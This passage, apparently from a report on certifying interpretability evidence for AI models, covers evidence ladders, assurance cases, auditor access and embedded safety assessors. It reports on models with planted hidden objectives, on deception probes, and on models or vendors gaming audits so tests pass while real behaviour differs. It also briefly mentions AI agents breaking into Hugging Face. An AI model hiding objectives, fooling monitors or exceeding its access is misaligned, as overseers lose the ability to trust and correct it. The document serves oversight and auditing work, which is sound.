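A claim has to meet every condition for its level and for the levels below it. As in RAIL, the weakest essential part sets the level, but here a missing item counts as a failure. At level 1, before seeing any results, the producer fixes the measurements and pass marks. A named person signs off each level.

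Reproduction by an outside group comes after the causal tests because a worthless result can still be reproducible. For example, a heatmap that only traces the edges in a CT scan will look the same in every laboratory.

### What goes into the file

The claim sheet records the choices that define a claim, from the system version to the events that make the claim lapse. It should also include the purpose of the explanation. Ward notes that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another, in which no accident is acceptable, needs to predict what the system will do. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) ask who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand, which kinds of interpretation suit them, and when they need those interpretations.

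The sheet also needs a line for assumptions, such as the bank's assumption that resetting a factor to the average produces an applicant who could exist. Research papers are a poor model for this. In May 2026 Lin and Liu audited ten papers that made causal claims about model internals and found that none had a section stating the assumptions those claims relied on. The sheet must also cite the full test specification, because audits of the same property can give different results under different specifications (*A framework for auditing grounding claims*, 2025).

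A model hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's file. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash changes, so an assessor can confirm that the tested model is the one in use. A bank that reaches a vendor's model only over the internet cannot compute a hash. It can instead record the vendor's version number and send the same hundred test applications every week, which would reveal many but not all unannounced changes.

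Raw scores matter more than averages because an assessor may want to apply a different measure. The failure log lists each case that failed and each analysis that the producer tried and dropped. Some of this material will be confidential. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests keeping sensitive evidence in a repository that only certain overseers and auditors can open. The bank could then give applicants a plain summary and let an auditor see the applications behind it. *Annexe 5* is under review after a change in the law.

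The tools differ between tabular models and language models, mainly because most tools for language models need the weights:

| Level | Loan model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim sheet and hash, with no special software | The same, plus the model's standing instructions and the tools it can use |
| 2 | SHAP or LIME (outputs are enough, though TreeSHAP needs the trees), and retraining on shuffled labels | TransformerLens or nnsight to record activations, and a copy with random weights (both need the weights) |
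| 3 | A script that resets factors, and Quantus for faithfulness and stability | Patching with the same packages, and SAELens for sparse autoencoders (both need the weights) |
| 4 | A way for outsiders to run the model | Weights, or supervised access to them, for internal claims |
| 5 | Scheduled reruns, and checks for changes in who applies | Scheduled reruns of searches and probes (probes need the weights) |

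SHAP, TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens all had new releases in 2025, but by then the original LIME package had gone about five years without one. Code written for a single research paper often gets no updates, so the evidence file should contain a copy of the code and the exact version of every package it uses.

No package assembles the whole file. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, based on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of more than 400 audit tools, concludes that the tools mostly focus on evaluation and offer little support for discovering harms or communicating results. A bank should therefore budget for staff who can write the argument connecting its test results to its claim.

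### Linking the evidence to the claim

Safety engineers call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the FDA and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, already promote assurance cases.

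The ICO guidance describes a chain that starts from a goal, such as fairness. Claims state the properties the system needs to meet the goal, arguments give reasons to believe the claims, and evidence documents the facts on which the arguments rely. Engineers often draw the chain in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains. In GSN a goal is a claim to justify, a strategy explains how to split it into sub-goals, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions sit beside the goal they qualify. The bank's case might look like this:

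| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | No factor missing from the letter lowered the applicant's score more than a factor in it |
| Context | Version 4.2, personal loans, letters sent without a manual check |
| Assumption | Resetting a factor to the average for narrow passes gives a realistic applicant |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the scores, the letter software and the sample |
| Sub-goal 1 | The ranking of factors matches the effect of resetting them |
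| Solution 1 | Raw scores and failure log for 1,000 letters |
| Sub-goal 2 | The software prints the factors it receives |
| Solution 2 | Comparison of the software's logs with the printed letters |
| Sub-goal 3 | The sample resembles the people the bank refuses |
| Solution 3 | Comparison of income, age and employment type in both groups |

Without the second sub-goal, the bank could file excellent attribution results while a software error put the wrong reasons in the post.

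The structure also shows how doubt accumulates. Suppose the bank is 95% confident in each sub-goal and needs all three. The doubts add up to at most 15%, so it can be at least 85% confident in the goal, whether or not the sub-goals are independent. With ten sub-goals at 95%, that minimum falls to 50%, and confidence would be about 60% if the sub-goals were independent. A long argument therefore needs stronger evidence at each step than a short one to reach the same confidence.

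A second piece of evidence for the same sub-goal helps less than it seems to if both pieces can be wrong for the same reason. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work showing that diverse evidence need not be independent. If the bank calculates both its Shapley values and reset tests from the same poorly chosen reference group, the results may agree and both be misleading. The paper also notes that notations such as GSN leave the logic of the claims to the analyst, so a well-formed diagram can contain a bad argument.

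Evidence about explanations is usually only part of a larger case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) examines where explanation methods fit into a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable but cannot assure safety alone. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* offers a template for explainability in digital mental health. It separates explanations of a particular result from explanations of how the organisation designed and governed the system, and calls for evidence on matters such as informed decision-making, funding and conflicts of interest. A bank could reuse much of that structure but would still have to supply its own faithfulness test.

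### Auditing claims about internals

Lan and colleagues use an invented medical case to show what an audit of internal evidence might involve. A model reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks, and researchers report that they have found the components responsible. The auditors define the behaviour, collect the model version, code and seeds, and read a sample of the prompts. They confirm that the altered prompts stay fluent while changing the clinical meaning, retrace how the researchers located the components, record baselines, and reproduce the main plots on held-out data, finding no problems at any step.

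The auditors then examine the researchers' measure of success, which was only the probability of the label "urgent". When they recompute the results as the difference between the raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the central claim.

Suppose, for example, that the model gives raw scores of 1 to "urgent", 2 to "non-urgent" and 2 to "unclear". It converts each score *z* to a probability by dividing e*ᶻ* by the sum for all three labels, so "urgent" gets about 16%. If patching a component lowers only the score for "unclear", from 2 to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to about 24%. But "urgent" is still one point behind "non-urgent", so the component does not affect the model's choice between those two labels. The auditors can discover this only if the file contains the raw scores for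 every label.

Lan and colleagues' other guidelines pair common pitfalls with checks. The table condenses them, and its last column places them on the illustrative ladder:

| Pitfall | What the auditor asks for | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A story that gives the model human motives | A description of what the component does to the output | 1 |
| A method that finds convincing patterns in any network | Results on random weights or shuffled labels | 2 |
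| AI-written labels that make random features sound meaningful | A comparison with random models, then causal tests | 2–3 |
| Favourable examples | Results on a random sample, including failures | 3 |
| An explanation that fails outside the original data | Held-out and altered inputs | 3 |
| Backup components that hide an effect | Several different removals, singly and together | 3 |
| Results that depend on wording | Several prompt formats, datasets and seeds | 3 |

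Where possible, the producer should first try the method on a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr builds such networks by compiling a program into a transformer, and InterpBench supplies 86 partly artificial ones. A method that fails this test should not be used to certify a network whose mechanism is unknown. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because these networks are much simpler than a commercial language model.

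Lan and colleagues also propose a system that links each claim to the particular plots, experiments and assumptions that support it, and links each of those to its own support. Reviewers could mark a link as weak or strong. If someone refuted an assumption, the software would mark every claim that depends on it as dubious and alert the people who follow those claims. Such alerts would have been useful when Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold in a deception probe's code, because a developer would not learn from an ordinary citation to the original paper that its own file relied on a faulty catch rate.

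The system could also calculate a suggested strength for each claim from the strength of its sources, using software that handles degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Lan and colleagues leave the final judgement to people and accept that a graph cannot replace a written argument or list every reason. The proposal is still a design, but a bank could apply the basic idea now by numbering every result in its file and listing, beside each sub-goal, the numbers of the results it depends on.

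### Eight requirements for governance

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, sets eight requirements that cover the whole process of auditing a model's internals. Domain experts define the safety properties, and technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them. Someone then translates the explanation into the experts' terms and estimates its coverage, which is how much of the behaviour it accounts for. If anyone corrects the model, auditors verify that the correction lasts and check for side effects.

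According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They cannot locate circuits automatically at scale, and they cannot faithfully translate circuits into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. The first failure limits how many claims anyone can test. The second affects even a single claim, because a doctor or loan officer might receive a clear sentence about the model without being told that it omits half of what the model did.

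The research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives an example of why translation is hard. An analyst finds a neuron that is active for a 72-year-old patient and labels it "age". But the neuron might instead respond to medical risk factors, or to any number above 50. The analyst therefore tests a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. If the neuron responds only to the young patient, the label was wrong, and a developer who had removed the neuron to correct an age bias would have damaged the model's legitimate assessment of risk. On the ladder, a label is at most level 2 until it passes a test like this.

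The requirement about corrections also applies to the bank. If the vendor retrains the loan model to stop it relying on postcodes, the bank should check that the reliance has not returned through another input and that the reasons in other applicants' letters are still right.

### The loan model on the ladder

The results in this example are illustrative. The bank reaches level 1 when it completes the claim sheet for its refusal letters. The pass mark on the sheet is 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen letters.

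For level 2, the bank reruns the analysis from the stored code and seeds and gets the same scores. The vendor retrains the model on shuffled labels, and the attribution scores change, as they should. The bank also needs a baseline, because many applicants fail for the same few reasons. It writes a fixed letter that gives everyone the four most common reasons, and this letter would pass the test for 31% of applicants. The real letters have to pass for much more than 31% to show that the attribution method adds anything.

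At level 3 the bank draws 1,000 new letters and resets the factors, singly and together. Of these, 968 pass, comfortably above the pass mark. The results by subgroup are less encouraging:

| Applicants | Letters tested | Letters that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 880 | 864 | 98% |
| Self-employed | 120 | 104 | 87% |
| All | 1,000 | 968 | 97% |

The claim sheet expressly includes self-employed applicants, so the bank should not use results from the salaried majority to justify a higher level for them. It splits the claim in two. The claim about self-employed applicants stops at level 2, and loan officers check those applicants' letters by hand until the bank fixes the explanations.

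The narrower claim about salaried applicants does not reach level 3 automatically, because the bank chose the restriction after seeing the results. The bank has to test the claim on a fresh sample. In that sample, 978 of 1,000 letters pass, and the claim reaches level 3.

Level 4 is realistic for this claim. An outside laboratory needs the applications, the code and permission to run the model, but not the weights, because the test changes inputs and records outputs. The main obstacle is the vendor's contract, which may forbid outsiders from testing the model. If it does, the claim stays at level 3 however good the results are.

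For level 5, the bank tests 200 letters a month and investigates if more than 10 fail. If the true failure rate stays at 2.2%, this will raise a false alarm in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the rate rises to 10%, the check has about a 99% chance of catching it in the first month. A rise to 6%, just beyond what the pass mark allows, could easily go unnoticed for a month or two, so the bank should also add up the results over each quarter. If an outside laboratory has also reproduced the result, this monitoring takes the claim about salaried applicants to level 5 for version 4.2, but monitoring cannot raise a claim to level 5 if it has not met level 4.

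### The hidden-objective claim on the ladder

The developer claims that its search finds planted objectives in test models but finds none in the model it plans to release. It qualifies for level 1 by recording this claim, the search procedure, and a pass mark of finding at least 9 in 10 planted objectives.

Level 2 requires a null check, which for a search means running it on models with no planted objective and counting the false alarms. This rules out some existing designs, such as the AuditBench agent, which would make its ten guesses even about a model with no planted objective. The developer has to add a rule for when the search may report that it found nothing. The claim can then reach level 2 if the developer also shows that the search has a low false alarm rate and clearly beats ordinary chat.

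It is unlikely to get further at present. With the best AuditBench tool, the agent had a 58% chance of finding a planted objective. A search with that chance of finding each of ten planted objectives would find nine or more only about 4% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. The human teams with broad access to Claude 3.5 Haiku did better, but they had only one planted objective to find.

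Ten test models are also too few for a reliable decision. A search that truly finds 70% of planted objectives would pass by luck about 15% of the time, while one that finds 90% would fail about 26% of the time. The developer needs many more test models, trained in different ways.

Causal tests are also difficult at level 3. The bank can reset missed payments and see how the score changes, but a developer whose search finds nothing has no component to switch off. The developer can run causal tests only on the planted objectives. Those tests show that the search found real mechanisms there, but not that the release model has no such mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists whether it is possible to verify that a harmful mechanism is absent as one of the field's unanswered questions.

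Even a much better search would face an obstacle at level 4, because an outside party would need the weights, the test models and probably the training data. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "audit gap" between the access that legal rules presume and the access that verifiers can get. In their reading, California's SB 53 implies some access to internals for claims about catastrophic capabilities, but outside evaluators work by voluntary agreement and their evidence is behavioural. They also cite more optimistic researchers who think audits with structured access are becoming practical for hidden objectives and overt sabotage. If those researchers are right, access could improve before the searches do, and outsiders could confirm how often the developer's search fails.

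The developer should therefore report level 2, along with the search's success rate on planted objectives. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs that rate as well as the level to judge how much a clean result should reassure them.

### Updates, fine-tunes and new populations

A level belongs to the version, population and use on the claim sheet, so a change to any of these raises the question of what survives. Under the illustrative ladder, the answers would be as follows:

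| Change | Effect on the level | What the producer does next |
|---|---|---|
| The bank moves the same model to new servers | None, if the hash matches and fixed test cases give the same scores | Records the check |
| The vendor retrains or fine-tunes the model | The old version keeps its level, and the new one starts at level 1 | Repeats the tests for levels 2 and 3, then asks the outside party to confirm them |
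| The bank starts lending to a new group | The level stands for the original group only | Writes a new claim and tests it on the new group |
| The bank changes the letter software | The claim is suspended | Repeats the tests of the software |
| The developer gives its model new tools | The claim lapses for that use | Repeats the search with the tools connected |
| Someone finds an error in the method | Every claim that depends on it is suspended | Corrects the error and recalculates from the raw scores |
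| Scheduled checks stop | Level 5 drops to level 4 | Resumes the checks |

The assessment starts again after every retraining, even when the new model is just as accurate, because equally accurate models can rely on different factors and the old explanations may no longer apply. Repeating the tests for levels 2 and 3 takes far less work than running them for the first version, since the bank already has the code, data and pass marks on file.

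Fine-tuning a language model raises a subtler problem because it may change how a documented circuit behaves. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues that certification bodies need reproducible tests that work across model versions, and suggests standard interventions to confirm that a circuit still behaves as before. The developer with the 40-head malware circuit could remove those heads from the new version and check whether refusals fall as much as they did in the old version. If they do, the old circuit still works. Fine-tuning could still have added a second route that lets some malware requests through, which this test would not detect, so the developer also has to repeat the behavioural tests and look for new components. The paper acknowledges that the tools, training and institutions for this kind of oversight do not exist at scale.

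*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* proposes a framework for agents, which act through tools and over many steps, that lets no evidence transfer from one deployment to another. This rule is sensible for the hidden-objective claim, since a model might pursue an objective only in a deployment that gives it the means. It would be excessive for a bank that opens a second branch with the same model, software and kind of applicant. The bank can treat the branch as the same context of use if it checks that the applicants are similar.

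### Whether a checklist creates false rigour

With any ladder, people are tempted to collect the items and stop thinking. Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terms enable "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. A vendor could fill a folder with hashes, seeds and signatures, choose an easy claim, and advertise level 3. Buyers might trust that more than an honest report with no level, and the ladder would then have made them worse off.

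Lan and colleagues' own work shows how this could happen. They built a simple tool in which a language model checks a written account of a circuit against ten criteria. A sample account passed eight, failing only those on different random seeds and on ties between components during the search. Because the tool checks only the written account, a well-written account of careless or invented experiments could get the same score. In their medical example, the study failed on only one point, so an assessor who counted passes would have given it a high mark, even though that failure was enough to invalidate the claim.

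Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision, and only part of a wider judgement. If a producer cannot follow a guideline for technical reasons, the auditor should report the extra uncertainty. They add that the alternative to written guidelines is informal expertise, which outsiders cannot check. They find the objection that the field moves too quickly for any standard weaker, because general techniques such as patching will outlast particular tools. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute similarly warn against using their argument templates merely as a compliance checklist, and want the people affected to help complete them.

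The ladder needs rules that leave vendors little to gain from box-ticking, because well-meant guidelines will not stop a determined vendor. A single failed essential test blocks a level, however many others pass. The vendor must publish the claim wherever it publishes the level. The assessor chooses some of the tests and can refuse a complete file if its argument is bad, but must give reasons that the vendor can contest.

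Assessors should be tested too. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) measures how often governance conclusions go beyond the evidence when researchers deliberately degrade it. A certification body could test its own assessors this way by secretly mixing flawed files in with the real ones. A file might lack a failure log, have a pass mark set after the results, or rely on a probe that only reads the input text. If the assessors grant level 3 to a third of these files, nobody should rely on their other level 3 approvals from that month.

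## Having an outside party reproduce the evidence

A claim can reach level 4 of the illustrative ladder only if an independent party reproduces its result. How much that party can confirm depends first on what the model's owner agrees to share.

### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

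| Access | What the assessor gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the assessor chooses | Test sets, hand-written attacks, resetting the factors in a loan application |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities or selected activations | Attacks guided by probabilities, and simple probes if the owner shares activations |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, but no way to copy the weights | Patching, sparse autoencoders, further training |
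| White-box | The weights themselves | The same analyses, on the assessor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, results of internal tests | Tracing a fault to its source and choosing better tests |

De facto white-box access suits certification best because the assessor can run nearly every analysis while the weights stay on the owner's servers, where the assessor can't leak them. In one version, the owner supplies a mock model and mock data, the assessor uses them to write an analysis, and the owner runs it on the real model and data. Owners can also host assessors on site, as nuclear facilities do for international inspectors, or bind them with the confidentiality rules that apply to financial auditors. However, Casper and colleagues warn that some intermediate results would let an assessor reconstruct the weights, so they want a process for settling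 disputes about particular requests.

One argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals uses the example of a language model that might pander to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander. The auditor would have much stronger evidence if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations. In practice, an auditor can only show that the classifiers it tried have failed, and a more flexible one might succeed.

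*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, since this provides evidence about the actual system. It also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the owner connects the auditor to the version customers use and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

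### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the difference between the access presumed by the evidence a rule accepts and the access independent verifiers can routinely get. In May 2026 they coded 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks as green, amber or red. Green means verifiers already have enough access, amber means special arrangements could close the gap, and red means closing it would take access nobody provides at scale.

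No instrument is fully green. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is part green and part amber because most of its claims can be checked from outputs. Sixteen others are amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. The three red instruments are the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems (Articles 14, 16 and 43), California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

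The coding is less reliable than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. SB 53 is the only red instrument among those four, and they describe it as having no civil penalties, although it provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They mention four red instruments in their text but list three in their table. They also code SB 53 red and the AI Act's Article 55 amber, although both get the same access code, behavioural tests plus documents, so the colour depends partly on how ambitious a claim the coder reads into the law.

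They also attribute their scale to Casper and colleagues, but it differs from the original. It places documentation one step above black-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat documentation as a separate kind of access. Its top level is access by state bodies, and the original has no level for the state.

The AI Act's high-risk rules are coded red, but Annex VII does allow some outside access. A notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by an EU country, can request access to a trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking have proved insufficient. This will apply to many medical devices, though assessors may lack the skills and tools to use that right. The vendor of a credit model does its own assessment, so no notified body has the right to request access.

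Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators often ask for a good process instead of proof. Their main point still holds. A developer can comply with a law about catastrophic risk even if no outsider has been able to check the developer's central claims, so a buyer should not treat compliance as evidence that someone has checked them.

### A pilot in six parts

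To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot with six elements, P1 to P6. The developer with the 40-head circuit could use it to support a claim that its model refuses requests for malware:

1. **Claim form (P1).** The claim reads "the model reliably refuses malware requests in this context". The verifier must be able to decide each case, using test prompts that it controls.
2. **Three lines of evidence (P2).** The developer supplies a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for malware, a patching result that identifies components whose removal lowers refusals, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.
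3. **Floors (P3).** Before the evaluation, the verifier or another independent body fixes the minimum results: an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, a patching effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and a before-and-after difference above zero. The contract between developer and verifier can raise these floors but not lower them.
4. **Reproduction in an enclave (P4).** The verifier repeats all three analyses with the developer's published code and logs any deviation.
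5. **Compute budget (P5).** The parties agree on a limit in advance, such as one day on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. This stops costs from creeping up and stops the verifier from testing until something fails.
6. **Publication (P6).** The verifier publishes a report whether it reproduced the results fully, partly or not at all.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. It can also produce a signed record of the code and model file it ran. This lets the developer keep its weights secret, and the verifier doesn't have to rely on the developer's claim about which version was tested.

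P4 has a serious weakness, because a verifier who runs the developer's code will repeat any mistake in it. For example, Cooney and colleagues corrected deception-probe code that had inflated the catch rate, and a verifier who had only rerun the original code would have confirmed the inflated rate. Verifiers should therefore write their own code for at least the main measurement.

### What is feasible at which size

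According to Seth and Sankarapu, probes and smaller patching experiments can already run in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but enclaves are too slow for full patching on models with 405 billion or more. Larger models also need more chips just to hold their parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the verifier needs two chips, and one chip-day of compute lasts twelve hours. A 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 GB and needs at least eleven chips, which would use up one chip-day in about two hours.

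The before-and-after comparison faces a different obstacle because it requires the model as it was before safety training. Developers may refuse to share that version for competitive reasons, and Seth and Sankarapu list this comparison as not yet feasible. The pilot as written therefore cannot be completed for most commercial models. It would be better to start with open-weight models whose developers have released versions from before and after safety training. Researchers could run all three analyses on those models without an enclave and check whether the floors make sense.

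### Whether the thresholds transfer

The AUROC floor is based on the scores of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes, which separated honest responses from deceptive ones. The pilot's probe has to recognise what a prompt asks for, which is usually much easier. A classifier that reads only the text might well reach 0.95 on malware requests, in which case the probe adds nothing. For concealed beliefs, however, later work found that deception probes performed close to chance on some models, so the same floor may be unattainable. The verifier should set a separate floor for each claim and require the probe to beat a text-only classifier on the same prompts.

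The protocol also sets no sample size. With 50 malware prompts and 50 harmless ones, a probe whose true AUROC is 0.95 could easily score anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to about 0.94 to 0.96.

Seth and Sankarapu give no source for the floor of 1.5 standard deviations, and the result depends on which standard deviation they mean. In the malware example, removing the circuit lowered the average probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.20. If the probability of refusal has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.25 ÷ √100 = 0.025.

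| What the developer removes | Fall in refusals | In standard deviations across prompts | In standard deviations of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit, with activations from harmless requests | 0.60 | 2.4 (passes) | 24 (passes) |
| The circuit, with average activations | 0.36 | 1.4 (fails) | 14 (passes) |
| 40 random heads | 0.04 | 0.2 (fails) | 1.6 (passes) |

Under the second reading, even a random set of heads passes. A usable minimum threshold would specify which standard deviation to use and which replacement activations to use, and would require that replacing the circuit's activations do far more damage than replacing those of random components.

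The before-and-after floor is the weakest of the three. If safety training left the probe's score unchanged, random variation would still produce a positive difference about half the time. An honest developer could also fail to meet the floor. A model may already recognise malware requests before safety training, which then only connects that recognition to refusal. The probe might then score 0.97 both before and after training, even though the developer's claim is true.

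### Reproducible results with the wrong explanation

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that reproducible evidence may not identify what keeps a model safe. A probe can give the same result in every laboratory, and removing a circuit can have the predicted effect every time, yet the real safety mechanism may lie elsewhere because networks spread a computation over many components. Developers could make this worse by training a model to have a tidy internal signal that passes the test but does little in use.

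They reply that they treat no single line of evidence as decisive. An error that affects one line may not affect the others, and gaming all three is harder than gaming one.

Agreement among the three lines of evidence is stronger support when their errors are more independent. If each line would wrongly support a false claim 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three would do so in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If half of each line's errors instead come from one shared cause, such as badly chosen prompts, all three would be wrong together in about 10% of cases. In the pilot, the three lines share a model, the developer's code and much of the data, and the before-and-after comparison reuses the probe or circuit from the other two. The reply is therefore sound in principle but weaker for this design. Using separate prompts and separately written code for each line would help more than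 adding a fourth measurement on the same data.

### Buying a model without its weights

A bank that rents a loan model, or a hospital that buys software for reading scans, usually has only black-box access, meaning it can run the model but not inspect its weights. It can still learn a good deal by changing the inputs and seeing how the outputs change. Suppose the hospital suspects that its pneumonia model relies on the label that portable scanners print in the corner of an image, since the sickest patients tend to get portable scans. Staff can paste the label onto other patients' scans, and if the scores rise, the model uses the label.

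Vendors can defeat some of these tests. *Interpretability as Alignment* notes that SHAP can be gamed so that harmless inputs seem important while the model bases its decisions on sensitive ones. A vendor can do this by building a model that detects the unrealistic applications SHAP generates and treats only those fairly. The bank can guard against this by also comparing real applicants who are alike in most respects. A vendor who sees the test cases could tune the model to them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect the evaluator's tests as well as the owner's model, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods to protect both. A simpler precaution is to mix test cases into ordinary traffic.

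Some questions need the vendor's cooperation, which the buyer has to secure before signing:

| Question | What the buyer can test alone | What to demand in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Do the stated reasons match the model's behaviour? | Reset factors, compare similar real cases | Permission for an outside laboratory to run the same tests |
| Is this still the version that someone tested? | Send fixed cases every week | A signed hash, notice of changes, and time to test before they take effect |
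| Does the network infer gender and use it? | Compare outcomes for similar men and women | The vendor runs the buyer's probe and intervention code and returns the raw scores |
| Did the training data cause a known fault? | Very little | A description of the data and the results of internal tests, including failures |
| Can the buyer show the evidence to others? | Not applicable | The right to give results to regulators and to publish the claim with its level |

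*Interpretability as Alignment* suggests that contracts for high-stakes systems could require vendors to trace decisions to circuits. This would be poor value for a loan model, because a circuit often covers only part of a behaviour, while the test in the third row of the table addresses the bank's question directly. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get any of these terms. Several hospitals that use the same product could commission one assessment together, provided each checks that its own patients resemble those in the test. If the vendor still refuses, the buyer has to either limit its claims to those the product's outputs can support or choose another product.

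### Assessors inside AI companies

Seth and Sankarapu based their coding on the access that evaluators had in 2024 and 2025. Two developers have since announced broader access for outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced such access for the nonprofit evaluator METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

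Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the withheld text. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture matters for interpretability because an analyst can hardly patch a network without knowing how its parts connect.

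In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The description of the terms below also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

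| Assessor | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
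| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce must show OpenAI its report in advance and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

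Critics say that this falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors as well.

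Time may limit assessors as much as access does. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

These arrangements improve on testing from outside, but none of them reproduces a specific claim about a model's internals. Goodfire works most directly on internals, but its main audience is the company it is assessing, so its work is closer to first-party testing. The others look mainly at behaviour, training records and written reasoning. The rule about internal-only models also conflicts with P6, because the public would never see a failed reproduction on one of them. The developer's claim about hidden objectives would therefore not reach level 4 just because assessors had worked in its offices.

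### Who could issue a certificate

Existing standards cover how to run a competent laboratory or certification body, but no published scheme appears to set requirements for interpretability claims.

| Standard or role | Whom it covers | What it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A test report on how many refusal letters match the loan model |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A decision that the result meets the scheme's requirements, and the certificate |
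| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems | A certificate about the vendor's procedures, but not about any letter |
| EU notified body | Outside assessors designated under EU law | Part of the approval of a scan reader, but nothing for most credit models |

A laboratory's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers only the tests listed in its scope, so accreditation for bias testing would not extend to activation patching. The laboratory also has to validate its methods and estimate the uncertainty of its results, which is feasible for reset tests on letters but hard for circuits. Under ISO/IEC 17065, nobody who evaluated a product can decide whether to certify it. Once somebody has written the certification scheme, the most practical route for the bank would be to get a report from an accredited laboratory and then a decision from a separate certification body.

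Certificates from notified bodies can last up to five years for AI in products and up to four years for Annex III systems, although a substantial modification requires a new assessment. These periods are too long for evidence about a model's internals, because the next retraining may make that evidence out of date.

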